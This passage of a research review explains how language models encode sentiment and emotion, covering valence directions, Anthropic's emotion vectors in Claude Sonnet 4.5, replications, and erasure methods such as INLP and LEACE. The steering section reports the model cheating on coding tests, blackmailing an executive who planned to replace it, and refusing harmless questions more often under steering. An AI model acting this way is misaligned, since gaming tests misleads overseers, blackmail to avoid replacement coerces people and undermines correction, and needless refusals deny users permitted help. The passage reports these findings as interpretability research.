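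A transformer keeps a separate activation for every token, so it could store the sentiment at "superb" and read it from there when needed. Tigges and colleagues found that it does not rely on this alone. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories in which one character loves parties, another hates them, and both receive an invitation. Each story ends with "Jack feels very", and the model has to choose between words like "excited" and "nervous". To answer correctly, it must track each character's feelings separately.

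The model does this partly by collecting information about each feeling at a neutral token. Some attention heads gather it at the comma after "Jack loves parties". When the name appears again near the end, other heads at "Jack" and "feels" attend to that comma and copy the information forward. Later heads then use it to predict the next word. The researchers call this the summarisation motif.

They measured its importance by patching the values that attention heads read at particular tokens, while holding the attention weights fixed so that attention couldn't shift to other tokens. Patching every token reduced the logit difference by 75 per cent. Patching only the phrases before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent, and patching only the commas and full stops reduced it by 37 per cent, about half of the full effect.

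Punctuation's share of the effect increased with distance. In a version of the experiment that used full stops, the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases when the story continued directly, and 1.15 times after 22 tokens of irrelevant text. The share also differed between models. In Mistral-7B, patching punctuation reduced the logit difference by 100 per cent and patching the phrases reduced it by 16 per cent, while in Qwen-7B the two effects were about equal.

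The same thing happens in real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas reduced Pythia-2.8B's accuracy on SST from 100 to 82 per cent, and replacing the entire activation at each comma with an average comma activation reduced it to 81. This is perhaps the best evidence that one direction can be enough, because removing everything else specific to each comma barely reduced accuracy further. However, the model only had to choose between "positive" and "negative". The other information at the commas might matter for a different question, such as what the reviewer had liked.

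In the earlier example, "My sister adored it, I wanted my money back", the sister's feeling may therefore be easiest to find at the comma. Reading only the last token risks missing it. Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, compared the last token with the whole text by training probes on every layer of three Llama 3 models. For the largest, with 8 billion parameters, the best accuracies were:

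| Dataset | Last token (layer) | Combined over all tokens (layer) |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, positive or negative | 95.3% (14) | 96.1% (3) |
| IMDB, positive or negative | 92.7% (11) | 95.8% (4) |
| Emotion, six classes | 68.9% (4) | 86.9% (0) |

SST-2 is the two-class version of SST. The best probes here combined the tokens by concatenating the mean, maximum and minimum of each activation value across them. Probes that read only the last token score just one to three points lower when classifying text as positive or negative, but 18 points lower when classifying six emotions, such as joy and fear. The last token thus seems to contain most of the information about whether the text is positive or negative, but much less about which emotion it expresses.

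The layer results fit the account from Tigges and colleagues. A probe that uses all the tokens detects polarity very well by layer 3 or 4, while the last token is most informative at layers 11 to 14, after attention has moved the information there. The result for emotions needs more caution because activations at layer 0 still depend largely on the individual words, so the probe may mostly respond to words like "scared". Di Palma and colleagues also found that a probe could be much more accurate than the model's own answers. On SST-2, the smallest model classified 72 per cent of reviews correctly when prompted directly without examples, while a probe on its activations reached 94.5 per cent.

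### Removing the valence axis

A valence direction can also be found without positive and negative labels. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG*, Radwan, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote one story for each of nine categories (eight emotions and neutral) and generated 50 paraphrases of each story. They averaged Qwen3-4B's activations for each category and took the direction along which the nine averages vary most, which they call the V-axis. Used alone, it separated positive from negative reviews in SST-2 with an AUC of 0.832, compared with 0.837 for a logistic regression trained on 5,000 labelled examples.

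To test whether such an axis matters for classifying sentiment, Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, removed it from three models at every token and layer and measured accuracy on SST-2. As a control, he removed three random directions from each model:

| Model | Accuracy before | After removing the V-axis | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.0% | 82.5% | 15% |
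| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | 99% |

The last column is calculated with chance at 50 per cent. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points on average. The axis therefore seems to carry all of the sentiment information in Qwen3-8B and a small part of it in Llama.

These figures may overstate how much of sentiment the axis carries. Radwan trained a classifier on the normal activations and kept it fixed while he removed the axis, rather than using the models' own answers. A fixed classifier can fail even when plenty of information remains. Suppose one direction holds the value 10 + 0.5v, where v is +1 or −1 for valence, a second holds v, and the classifier adds them and subtracts 10. Its score is 1.5v, which always has the right sign. Setting the first direction to zero changes the score to v − 10, which is always negative, so accuracy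 falls to 50 per cent. But the second direction still separates the reviews perfectly, and a retrained classifier would use it. Tigges and colleagues avoided this particular problem by replacing the position along the direction with its average instead of zero, and by using the model's own predictions.

Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers could make up for the missing sentiment neuron because they were trained without it. Similarly, training a new classifier after removing the V-axis would show how much valence the rest of the activation carries. Radwan doesn't claim that the axis is the unique cause of sentiment classification. He found that adding it to the activations could steer Llama and Mistral models but had no measurable effect on Qwen and Gemma models, even though ablating it had its largest effect in a Qwen model.

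The random directions are also a weaker control than they seem. Removing a direction changes an activation by its projection onto that direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the projection onto a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the activation's length, but it can be much larger for a direction chosen because activations vary along it. Removing the V-axis may do more damage partly because it changes the activations more.

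Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, controlled for this in two small Qwen2.5 models. They found directions for eight emotions, together spanning seven dimensions. They then removed just enough of this subspace to change the activations as much as removing a random seven-dimensional subspace did. On tweets, removing the emotion subspace lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing the random one in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger. On SST-2 the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yet a probe given only the eight emotion scores classified the tweets with 88.7 and 90.7 per cent accuracy.

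These small effects don't contradict the 76 per cent from Tigges and colleagues. Khan and colleagues intervened at one layer, and matching the size of the change can mean removing only part of the emotion subspace. They found that, on tweets, emotion directions matter only slightly more than others for the same amount of disturbance. They didn't measure how much accuracy the models would lose without any emotion information.

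### Neutral sentences lie off the line

A sentiment direction fitted to one kind of text can work well on others. In *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?*, Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues (2026) tested this with a network that turns each sentence into a single vector, on texts that included nineteenth-century Danish hymns, Hemingway, letters, newspapers and Facebook posts. They fitted a mean-difference direction to each of three collections and compared its scores with human ratings of valence. The rank correlations were 0.66 to 0.70 on the collection used to fit the direction and 0.64 to 0.67 on the others. Because these directions were fitted to real text and transferred well, the large drop from the film template to real reviews looks more like a limitation of the template.

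But the average neutral sentence lies off to one side of the line between the negative and positive averages. The three averages form a triangle, and the individual sentences form a curved cloud, the banana of the title. Neutral sentences therefore share something that their position on the valence line doesn't show. Lyngbaek and colleagues examined only one model and didn't establish what that shared feature is. It could be subject matter, for example, if neutral sentences more often describe places and events.

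A second direction could capture whether a text expresses any feeling at all. Tigges and colleagues found that language models have a direction for valenced words, meaning positive or negative ones, in addition to the sentiment direction that tells the two apart. With the valenced direction as the first coordinate and sentiment as the second, a positive word might be at (1, 1), a negative one at (1, −1) and a neutral one at (0, 0), forming a triangle. A review that mixes praise and anger equally might be at (1, 0), so the sentiment direction alone would give it the same reading as "The film lasts two hours".

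## What else do language models encode about emotion?

Fear, anger and sadness are all negative, so a valence direction alone cannot distinguish them. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a direction for each of 171 emotions in the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also found that the model represents the other speaker's emotion, and emotions that a speaker doesn't show, along directions that a probe for openly expressed emotion would mostly miss.

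### Making an emotion vector

The researchers first had Claude write short stories about characters who feel each emotion. For each emotion, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. This made 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so one story conveys desperation by describing a man who checks his bank account every hour after his rent cheque has bounced.

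They then ran the model on the stories and averaged its activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. The vector for emotion e is

v_e = m_e − m,

where m_e is the mean activation for the stories about e and m is the mean over all 171 emotions. This is the mean difference again, except that it compares each emotion with all the others instead of with one opposite. Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the topics cancel. Anything else that all the stories share cancels too, including, for the most part, the fact that they are emotional at all.

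The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce these responses, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, found the principal components that together explained half of the variance, and removed each emotion vector's projection onto them. If neutral dialogues vary a lot in how technical they are, for example, this removes technicality from the vector for "bored". It can't remove a confound that is absent from neutral dialogues, such as the pounding hearts in stories about fear. The main results also held without this step. Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Google's Gemma-2-27B with new stories from Claude in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, where the step removed 18 per cent of the variance in the vectors.

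### The 59 per cent outside the first two components

The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounts for 26 per cent of their variance and the second for 15 per cent (some of the paper's figures give 27 and 14). Psychologists collected human ratings of valence and arousal for 45 of these emotions in the 1970s. The emotions' positions on the first component correlate with the valence ratings at r = 0.81, and their positions on the second correlate with the arousal ratings at r = 0.66. Squaring these correlations shows that valence ratings account for about 66 per cent of the variation along the first component, and arousal ratings for about 44 per cent along the second. Neither component is a pure measure of valence or arousal, though noise in the ratings also lowers the correlations.

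The remaining 59 per cent is a share of the differences between 171 average vectors, not of everything the model encodes about emotion. It also doesn't measure how much of that remainder affects the model's output.

Part of the remainder is probably also arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues found that arousal is spread across the second and third components in a mixture that depends on the layer. In Hollowell's replication, the third component explained 11.6 per cent of the variance, and the second and third together tracked arousal better than the second alone (0.75 against 0.67).

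Some of the variation outside the first two components may distinguish emotions that are about equally unpleasant and intense, such as fury and terror. When Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten clusters, fury and terror fell into different clusters. But the clustering used all the dimensions, so it doesn't show how much of the separation comes from outside the first two components.

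The remainder may also include things that have little to do with emotion. Averaging 1,200 stories removes most of the random variation, but if stories about sleepiness tend to mention beds and yawns, the average will still reflect them.

Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found that the differences between emotions spread over many dimensions in other models too. They used the participation ratio, which equals k when k dimensions have equal variance, and obtained about 17 for Gemma-2-9B and 9 to 14 for Mistral-7B. They expect much of this spread to be noise and irrelevant variation. Their measure of distance may also inflate the ratio. For Gemma, they measured the distance between each pair of 20 emotions by the accuracy of a classifier that separates the two. These accuracies averaged over 90 per cent, so most emotions were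 about equally far apart by this measure, and 20 equally distant points always spread evenly over 19 dimensions.

Sofroniew and colleagues do not find the overall geometry surprising. They expect that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words themselves, might show something similar. Hollowell tested a version of this with Gemma's static embeddings, the fixed vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. He averaged them over the same stories and compared the result with layer 31 of 46:

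| Measure | Static embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of first component with valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of second component with arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.960 | 0.987 |

Much of the geometry therefore comes from the words in the stories, and finding it in a later layer is weak evidence that the model has computed anything about emotion. Arousal is the exception, since it hardly appears until the layers have processed the text.

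### The other speaker's emotion

A model that reads a conversation has to distinguish the two speakers' emotions. To study this, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion at random, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. They computed one set of vectors for the human's emotion and one for the assistant's from activations on the human's turns, then did the same with activations on the assistant's turns, for four sets in total.

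The vectors for the human's emotion on the human's turns were very similar to those for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's turns. The two sets of vectors for the listener's emotion also resembled each other. But on the same turns, the speaker's vector for an emotion was nearly perpendicular to the listener's vector for that emotion. The model thus seems to represent the speaker's anger, for example, differently from the listener's, with no special representation for users or assistants. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" showed the same pattern.

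The two sets nevertheless have the same internal layout, in that emotions with similar vectors in one set also have similar vectors in the other. Suppose, for example, that the present speaker's joy, calm and sadness lie at (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0, 0), and the other speaker's at (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1, 0). Within each set, joy is opposite to sadness and perpendicular to calm, but every vector in one set is perpendicular to every vector in the other. A valence probe that measures only the first coordinate therefore gives no information about the other speaker. If a support agent replies calmly to a furious customer, the probe's output depends only on the agent's emotion, even when the same activations represent the customer's fury.

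In the real model the separation is less clean. The vector for an angry other speaker has a cosine similarity of 0.36 with the present speaker's "sorry" vector and 0.34 with "guilty", so it may partly represent a reaction to the anger. The steering results fit this interpretation. When the researchers added the present speaker's "afraid" vector while the model answered "Hi, Claude.", the model pleaded for help. It gave a reassuring reply with the other speaker's "afraid" vector and apologized with the other speaker's "angry" vector. Some other vectors produced replies that made little sense. The researchers warn that the reactions could come from the dialogues, because Claude may have written more convincing ones when the two randomly chosen emotions suited each other.

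Models seem to represent the emotions of third parties, such as the sister who adored the film, differently. The researchers wrote 16 texts that give two people different emotions and then mention both people again. At a later word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weakly active in the early layers and more active in the later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. This resembles what Tigges and colleagues saw when a name reappeared in their stories. The researchers found no direction that tracks one character's emotion at every token, so attention may retrieve that emotion when it becomes relevant.

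### Deflected emotion

For another set of dialogues, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model describe a character's real emotion and then write a conversation in which the character displays a different one. In one dialogue, Cameron has just missed a third promotion and is desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the person who got the job will do well. The 15 emotions gave 15 × 14 = 210 pairs of real and displayed emotion, and each pair had 100 dialogues. For each real emotion, the researchers averaged the activations on the character's turns across all displayed emotions.

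The new vectors had very low cosine similarity to those from the stories, which suggests that the model represents Cameron's desperation differently from open desperation. The researchers then removed the part of the new vectors that lies in the subspace containing 99 per cent of the variance in the story vectors. The new vectors kept about 80 per cent of their length, or about 64 per cent of their squared length.

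The new vectors don't seem to represent a hidden feeling either. In ordinary text, those for negative emotions activate when the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't express, as when someone who has reason to be angry says "I am not angry". The researchers also steered the model on a prompt in which Jack has threatened to kill David over a debt, and a friend asks David whether she can help. Without steering, David says that he is afraid. With the new "afraid" vector added, he insists that he isn't afraid of anything. With the story vector for "afraid" subtracted instead, he says he is glad she asked and explains the problem. The researchers therefore call the new vectors "emotion deflection" vectors.

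The anger deflection vector activated when the assistant replied calmly to insults, but not when a user described an injustice and the assistant responded with open disapproval. It also activated while the model wrote a politely worded blackmail email. Steering with the deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. This suggests that the vectors do not represent suppressed anger or desperation.

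The vectors for positive emotions were hard to interpret, and the researchers cannot explain why some deflection vectors also activated when users praised the assistant. But the results for negative emotions still show a weakness of ordinary valence probes. A probe trained on openly expressed emotion would probably classify Cameron's replies as calm.

### From word to context

An emotion vector also responds to different things in different layers. In one test, a user says they feel great because they have taken Tylenol and their pain is gone. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. Activations along the "terrified" vector hardly differ between the two versions in early layers, but in later layers they are higher for the dangerous dose. A probe in an early layer would register the cheerful wording, while one in a later layer might register the danger.

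Another pair of prompts says that a marriage is going either well or badly, then continues with the same sentence about an anniversary party. At the word that differs between the prompts, the activation of the "happy" vector differs most in the early layers. During the party sentence, the difference nearly disappears from the early layers but persists in the late ones. Negation is handled similarly. At the emotion word, "feeling" and "not feeling" an emotion give similar activations in early layers, but by the late layers the negated version's activation is close to zero.

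The same direction can also reflect the user's mood at one token and the tone of the coming reply a few tokens later. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differs from the one that would suit the reply, such as a message from a user who is worried about AI. They measured the emotion vectors at the end of the user's message and at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. Readings at the colon correlated more strongly with those during the reply (r = 0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59).

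### What steering changes

To test whether the vectors affect the model's choices, Sofroniew and colleagues listed 64 activities, from earning someone's trust to defrauding elderly people. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, and used the answers to give each activity an Elo score, as in chess rankings. Then they added an emotion vector to the activations at half of the activities and repeated the comparisons. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been evenly matched with another would win about 77 per cent of their comparisons after the first change and 15 per cent after the second.

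The researchers steered the model with 35 vectors. Before steering, they had measured the correlation between each vector's activation at an activity and the activity's score. Vectors with a more positive correlation also raised scores more when the researchers added them (r = 0.85). Steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers, although the activations predicted preferences about equally well in other layers.

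This experiment used strong steering, adding a vector half as long as a typical activation. When the researchers asked the model to describe the activities under equally strong steering, its answers could leave out the activity itself. With "blissful" added, the model answered a question about defrauding elderly people with cheerful text about making someone's day brighter. Some of the shift in preferences may therefore reflect a garbled reading of the activity rather than a more favourable view of it.

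The experiments on cheating used much weaker steering, at most a tenth of the typical length. The model had to write code that passes a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. One task asked for a function that sums a list faster than Python can. The model could cheat by checking that the first few numbers are evenly spaced and then applying a formula that works only for evenly spaced lists. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 per cent with the "desperate" vector subtracted to about 70 per cent with it added. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65 per cent with the vector subtracted to about 10 per cent with it added.

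On the list task, the unsteered model cheated 30 per cent of the time. Steering it slightly toward "desperate" raised this to 100 per cent, but the text showed no clear signs of desperation or any other emotion, so a sentiment classifier reading only the output would probably have missed the change. Subtracting "calm" had the same effect on cheating, but that text contained outbursts in capital letters. Steering alone doesn't prove that desperation causes the unsteered model to cheat. An unsteered transcript makes this more plausible, because activation along "desperate" rose with each failed attempt and fell once the cheat had passed the tests.

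Valence does not explain all of these effects. In another test, the model learns that the executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 per cent, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it to zero. But the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail, despite their opposite valence. This is better evidence than the 59 per cent that something beyond valence matters for behaviour. The model's preferences between activities, by contrast, seem to depend largely on valence. The more positive an emotion is, the higher the correlation between its vector's activation and the model's preference for an activity (r = 0.76).

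Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for human-like patterns of expression and behaviour that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The model uses the same representations for the user, the assistant and fictional characters.

### Do other models have the same structure?

Hollowell's replication is the closest to the original. He used a base model, one without the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, so the structure he found must come from learning to predict text. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, applied a similar method to two smaller models, with only nine stories per emotion. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, used internet comments with labels for 27 emotions instead of stories.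 The table shows how well a single principal component tracked ratings of each attribute:

| Study | Model | Valence (r) | Arousal (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma-2-27B | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.89 | 0.54 |

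The numbers are not strictly comparable, because the last three rows give the best results across layers and Sun and colleagues used the model's own ratings of the emotions. Still, valence is clearly the main axis in all five models. This result also doesn't depend on Claude's style of fiction. Hollowell used stories from Claude, and *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) also builds its valence vectors from passages by a Claude model, but the other two studies in the table did not use text from Claude.

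The results for arousal are less stable. With stories from Apertus instead of Gemma, van der Ben and colleagues' correlations dropped to 0.17 and 0.21. The results also depend on the number of emotions. When Hollowell repeated his analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for the second component fell from 0.67 to 0.43, close to what Sun and colleagues found with their 27. He therefore doesn't count arousal as replicated, even though his figure almost equals the original.

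Arousal may still be readable when no single component tracks it. Sun and colleagues combined several components in a regression that predicted arousal with r = 0.87, though a regression on only 27 emotions can fit partly by chance. When they applied the resulting directions to 44,728 single words, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. They note that arousal depends more on context, which single words lack.

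The models also differ in where valence is the main axis. In Apertus the correlation is near zero in the first half of the layers and then rises sharply. In Gemma-4-E4B it peaks before the middle and is close to zero by layer 18. But the overall arrangement of the emotions hardly changes there, so valence has probably moved to other components instead of disappearing. In *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026) used probes for six emotions and found that the prompt also makes a difference. On tweets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B's last token never exceeded 57 per cent accuracy without an instruction, but reached 81 per cent when the prompt asked the model to identify the emotion. Emotion directions from one of their datasets worked on the others with little loss.

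Researchers describe the shape of the arrangement differently. Sun and colleagues report a circle, as in a well-known psychological model in which emotions surround a neutral centre. The circle is rough, because the standard deviation of the emotions' distances from the centre is 25 to 36 per cent of the mean, depending on the model. Choi and Weber report a V, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. The V is closer than the circle to the triangle that Lyngbaek and colleagues found for positive, negative and neutral sentences. Different methods may explain part of the disagreement, because Sun and colleagues fitted their two axes to ratings of valence and arousal, while Choi and Weber fitted theirs to the distances between emotions.

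Choi and Weber also discuss a 2025 study by Zhao and colleagues, who found that models organise emotions in a hierarchy, with more complex hierarchies in larger models. The study examined the models' output probabilities, so it doesn't show that the activations are arranged hierarchically.

Hollowell also ran Gemma on 47,274 documents of ordinary text and found the token where each vector's activation was highest. For 90 of the 171 vectors, that token was a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word such as "the". Many of the numbers were part of placeholders for people's names, such as "NAME_1", in emotional passages. This could be a quirk of the placeholders, or another case of models collecting sentiment at names and punctuation. The highest activations tended not to distinguish between similar emotions. For example, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked at the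 same token.

There is evidence that such directions influence the output of Llama as well as Claude. Sun and colleagues steered Llama along their valence axis and moved the valence of its text up or down by about 0.75 on a five-point scale. Steering along the arousal axis changed the intensity of the text with almost no effect on its valence. It also changed how often the model refused requests. On one set of harmless questions, lowering arousal raised refusals from 20 to 86 per cent, while steering along random directions had no systematic effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that words typical of refusals, such as "sorry", differ in valence and arousal from words typical of compliance, so steering changes how likely the model is to produce them. It is less obvious how this would explain why the "desperate" direction leads to different code.

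The evidence for separate vectors for the other speaker, deflection vectors, and effects on cheating and blackmail comes only from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither Hollowell nor van der Ben and colleagues used steering or looked for speaker-specific or deflected emotion.

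## How many directions does a concept occupy?

A probe for valence reads one direction. If a new probe can still predict valence after researchers remove that direction, they can keep removing directions until no probe succeeds. The number they remove depends partly on how the activations mix valence with other attributes, so a second successful probe may not mean that valence occupies two directions. Some published work nevertheless treats this count as the number of dimensions a network uses for an attribute.

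### Removing one direction after another

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the usual procedure, iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For an attribute with two values, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe on the activations.
2. Ablate the probe's direction w, by subtracting from every activation its component along w.
3. Train a new probe on the edited activations. Nothing varies along w any more, so the new probe's direction is perpendicular to w.
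4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common class.

Ravfogel and colleagues tried this on GloVe vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers. They used the 7,500 words most associated with men, the 7,500 most associated with women and 7,500 neutral words. A linear probe could initially separate the male words from the female ones with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to 54.4 per cent after ten rounds of INLP, but only to 80.7 per cent after removing ten directions people had chosen, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy was 49.3 per cent, about chance, though a nonlinear probe still reached 85 per cent. For short biographies represented by BERT, they used 300 probes. They concluded that gender occupies "dozens to hundreds" of perpendicular directions.

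But each word in the word experiment was labeled male or female by its projection onto a single direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", so that projection alone is enough to label every word correctly. The other directions predict the labels because they correlate with this one across the vocabulary. They may well reflect real associations with gender, but 35 rounds can't show that the label depends on 35 separate numbers.

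### One edit instead of many

Defeating linear probes takes far fewer than 35 rounds. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same mean activation. Their result covers every convex loss, including those normally used to train linear probes. With a convex loss, a probe's average loss on a class is at least as high as its loss on the class mean. A probe therefore does no better on the real activations than it would if each were replaced by its class mean. If the means are equal, the replaced activations are identical, so the probe cannot use them to tell the classes apart.

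An attribute with two values has only one difference between means, so one edit is enough. Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the smallest such edit, measured by the average squared change to the activations. Write δ for the difference between the two class means, m for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how their numbers vary together. For two classes, LEACE replaces h with

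h − [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − m) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)] δ.

The vector Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of the best least-squares probe. LEACE uses this direction to calculate how much to subtract from each activation, but subtracts along the mean difference, δ. INLP uses the probe's direction for both. When the probe's direction differs from the mean difference, LEACE is an oblique projection, meaning that it moves each activation at a slant to the probe's direction.

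For a concept with K classes, the differences between the class means span at most K − 1 dimensions. Belrose and colleagues erased 18 part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. Erasure harmed BERT's word predictions most at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with INLP, so the two methods suggest different conclusions about the network. Belrose and colleagues point out that the INLP result is hard to attribute to parts of speech when the edit removes hundreds of dimensions.

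Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, had already found that one projection along the mean difference hid gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less. Most of INLP's effects on their measures of bias came after linear probes could no longer detect gender, so we can't say the later rounds removed information that a linear probe could read.

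The guarantee has limits even for linear readings. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still have an informative AUC when the class means are equal. Suppose that, after erasure, nine in ten positive texts score +1, the tenth scores −9, and every negative text scores 0. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression learns nothing from the score. But a random positive text still outscores a random negative one 90 per cent of the time, which is an AUC of 0.9. Nonlinear probes can recover more, and newer methods such as the one in *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) try to block those as well.

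### Why the count is not a dimension

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, use a very small example to show that INLP's large counts do not necessarily reflect how widely a network spreads an attribute.

Let S and N be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The label is the sign of S, and the activation is the pair (S + aN, N), where a is a constant. For example, S could be valence and N arousal, so that the first number mixes the two and the second contains arousal alone. Subtracting a times the second number from the first recovers S exactly. The activation therefore contains the same information for every a, and the label always depends on just one weighted sum of the two numbers.

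With a = 0, the activation is (S, N) and the probe's direction is (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves only N, which contains no information about the label, so the count is one.

With a = 1, the activation is (S + N, N). The best probe has direction (1, −1), because (S + N) − N = S. Removing this direction leaves the projection onto the perpendicular direction (1, 1), which is proportional to S + 2N. Its correlation with S is 1/√5, or about 0.45. For normally distributed numbers with correlation r, the signs agree with probability ½ + arcsin(r)/π. A new probe therefore predicts the label correctly about 65 per cent of the time, so INLP needs a second round.

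| | a = 0 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | (S, N) | (S + N, N) |
| Direction of first probe | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| What remains after removing it | N | S + 2N |
| Accuracy of second probe | 50% | 65% |
| Rounds needed | 1 | 2 |

The second round removes everything else in the activation, including N. A single oblique edit would have removed S and kept all of N. It subtracts S from the first number, which turns (S + N, N) into (N, N). LEACE makes this edit here because the difference between the class means lies along (1, 0).

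Jin and colleagues prove that the count is one when a = 0 and two otherwise, both for ordinary least squares and with the usual penalty on large weights. When a is small, the leftover information is too weak to notice in practice. A linear prediction from what remains explains about 13 per cent of the label's variance at a = 1, but only 0.6 per cent at a = 0.1. A researcher who stops when the probe's score falls below some threshold might therefore count only one direction at a = 0.1.

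The error can be much larger with more dimensions. In another construction, the activation has eight numbers and the attribute depends on two. Removing one direction at a time gave the correct count of two when the mixing only rotated the activations. When the mixing stretched some directions at least three times as much as others, the procedure counted all eight dimensions of the space in each of the 50 mixings tried at each strength.

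This criticism targets a 2026 study of video models, which counted how many perpendicular probes could be trained before performance reached chance. The study took counts in the tens as evidence that the models spread physical variables over many dimensions. Jin and colleagues applied its published procedure to artificial data in which the attribute was an angle and each activation had four numbers. Without mixing, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. With a = 1, it lasted 5.75 rounds on average, with a cap of eight. Since each round removed two directions, that makes 11 or 12 directions in a four-dimensional space, which is possible because successive removals in this version of the procedure can overlap.

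Donnelly and Roegiest's classifiers showed that at least two perpendicular directions predict sentiment in the network that Radford and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews. In the example above, (1, −1) and (1, 1) are also perpendicular and both predict the label, but only S determines it. Sentiment in the network could likewise be a single quantity that other features correlate with.

A small sample can also make one representation look like two. Jin and colleagues generated 1,024-dimensional activations in which only the first dimension determined the label, estimated the difference between the class means, and removed that direction. A new probe still reached an AUC of 0.881 when they used 100 examples for the estimate, and 0.572 when they used 8,000. The estimated direction had missed part of the true one, and a researcher could easily have mistaken the remainder for a second representation.

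Jin and colleagues accept that INLP prevents linear probes from reading the attribute and that the steering results in the video study still stand. They also accept that researchers may want to study a network in its own coordinates, provided they say so. There is a reasonable case for this, because many language models rescale each activation according to its overall size before each layer, so lengths in those coordinates affect the computation. But a count of directions in those coordinates still depends on the coordinates, the probe and the stopping rule. It doesn't measure the smallest number of weighted sums that contain all the activation's information about the attribute, which is one in the example.

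### Does a full probe beat one direction?

Instead of removing directions, researchers can compare the best single direction with a probe that uses the whole activation. If that probe predicts the concept no better, the rest of the activation seems to add nothing.

In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the mean-difference direction with a logistic regression on all 1,024 activation values in Qwen3-0.6B, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions. Both methods distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 99.75 per cent accuracy and an AUC of 1.00. Nabi takes this as evidence that the distinction is effectively one-dimensional for these prompts.

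The result can't show that the distinction has only one dimension, because a linear probe for two classes is itself a single direction plus a cut-off, however many numbers it takes as input. Nabi also tested the full probe's weights as a single direction, which necessarily ranks the prompts exactly as the full probe does. The comparison with the mean difference does show that a simple estimate of the direction works as well as an optimised one.

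The scores were also already at the maximum of 1.00, so a full probe that found something extra couldn't have scored any higher. Several directions can evidently separate the prompts, because around the middle of the network the mean difference and the probe's weights both did so almost perfectly, even though the cosine similarity between them fell to about 0.73.

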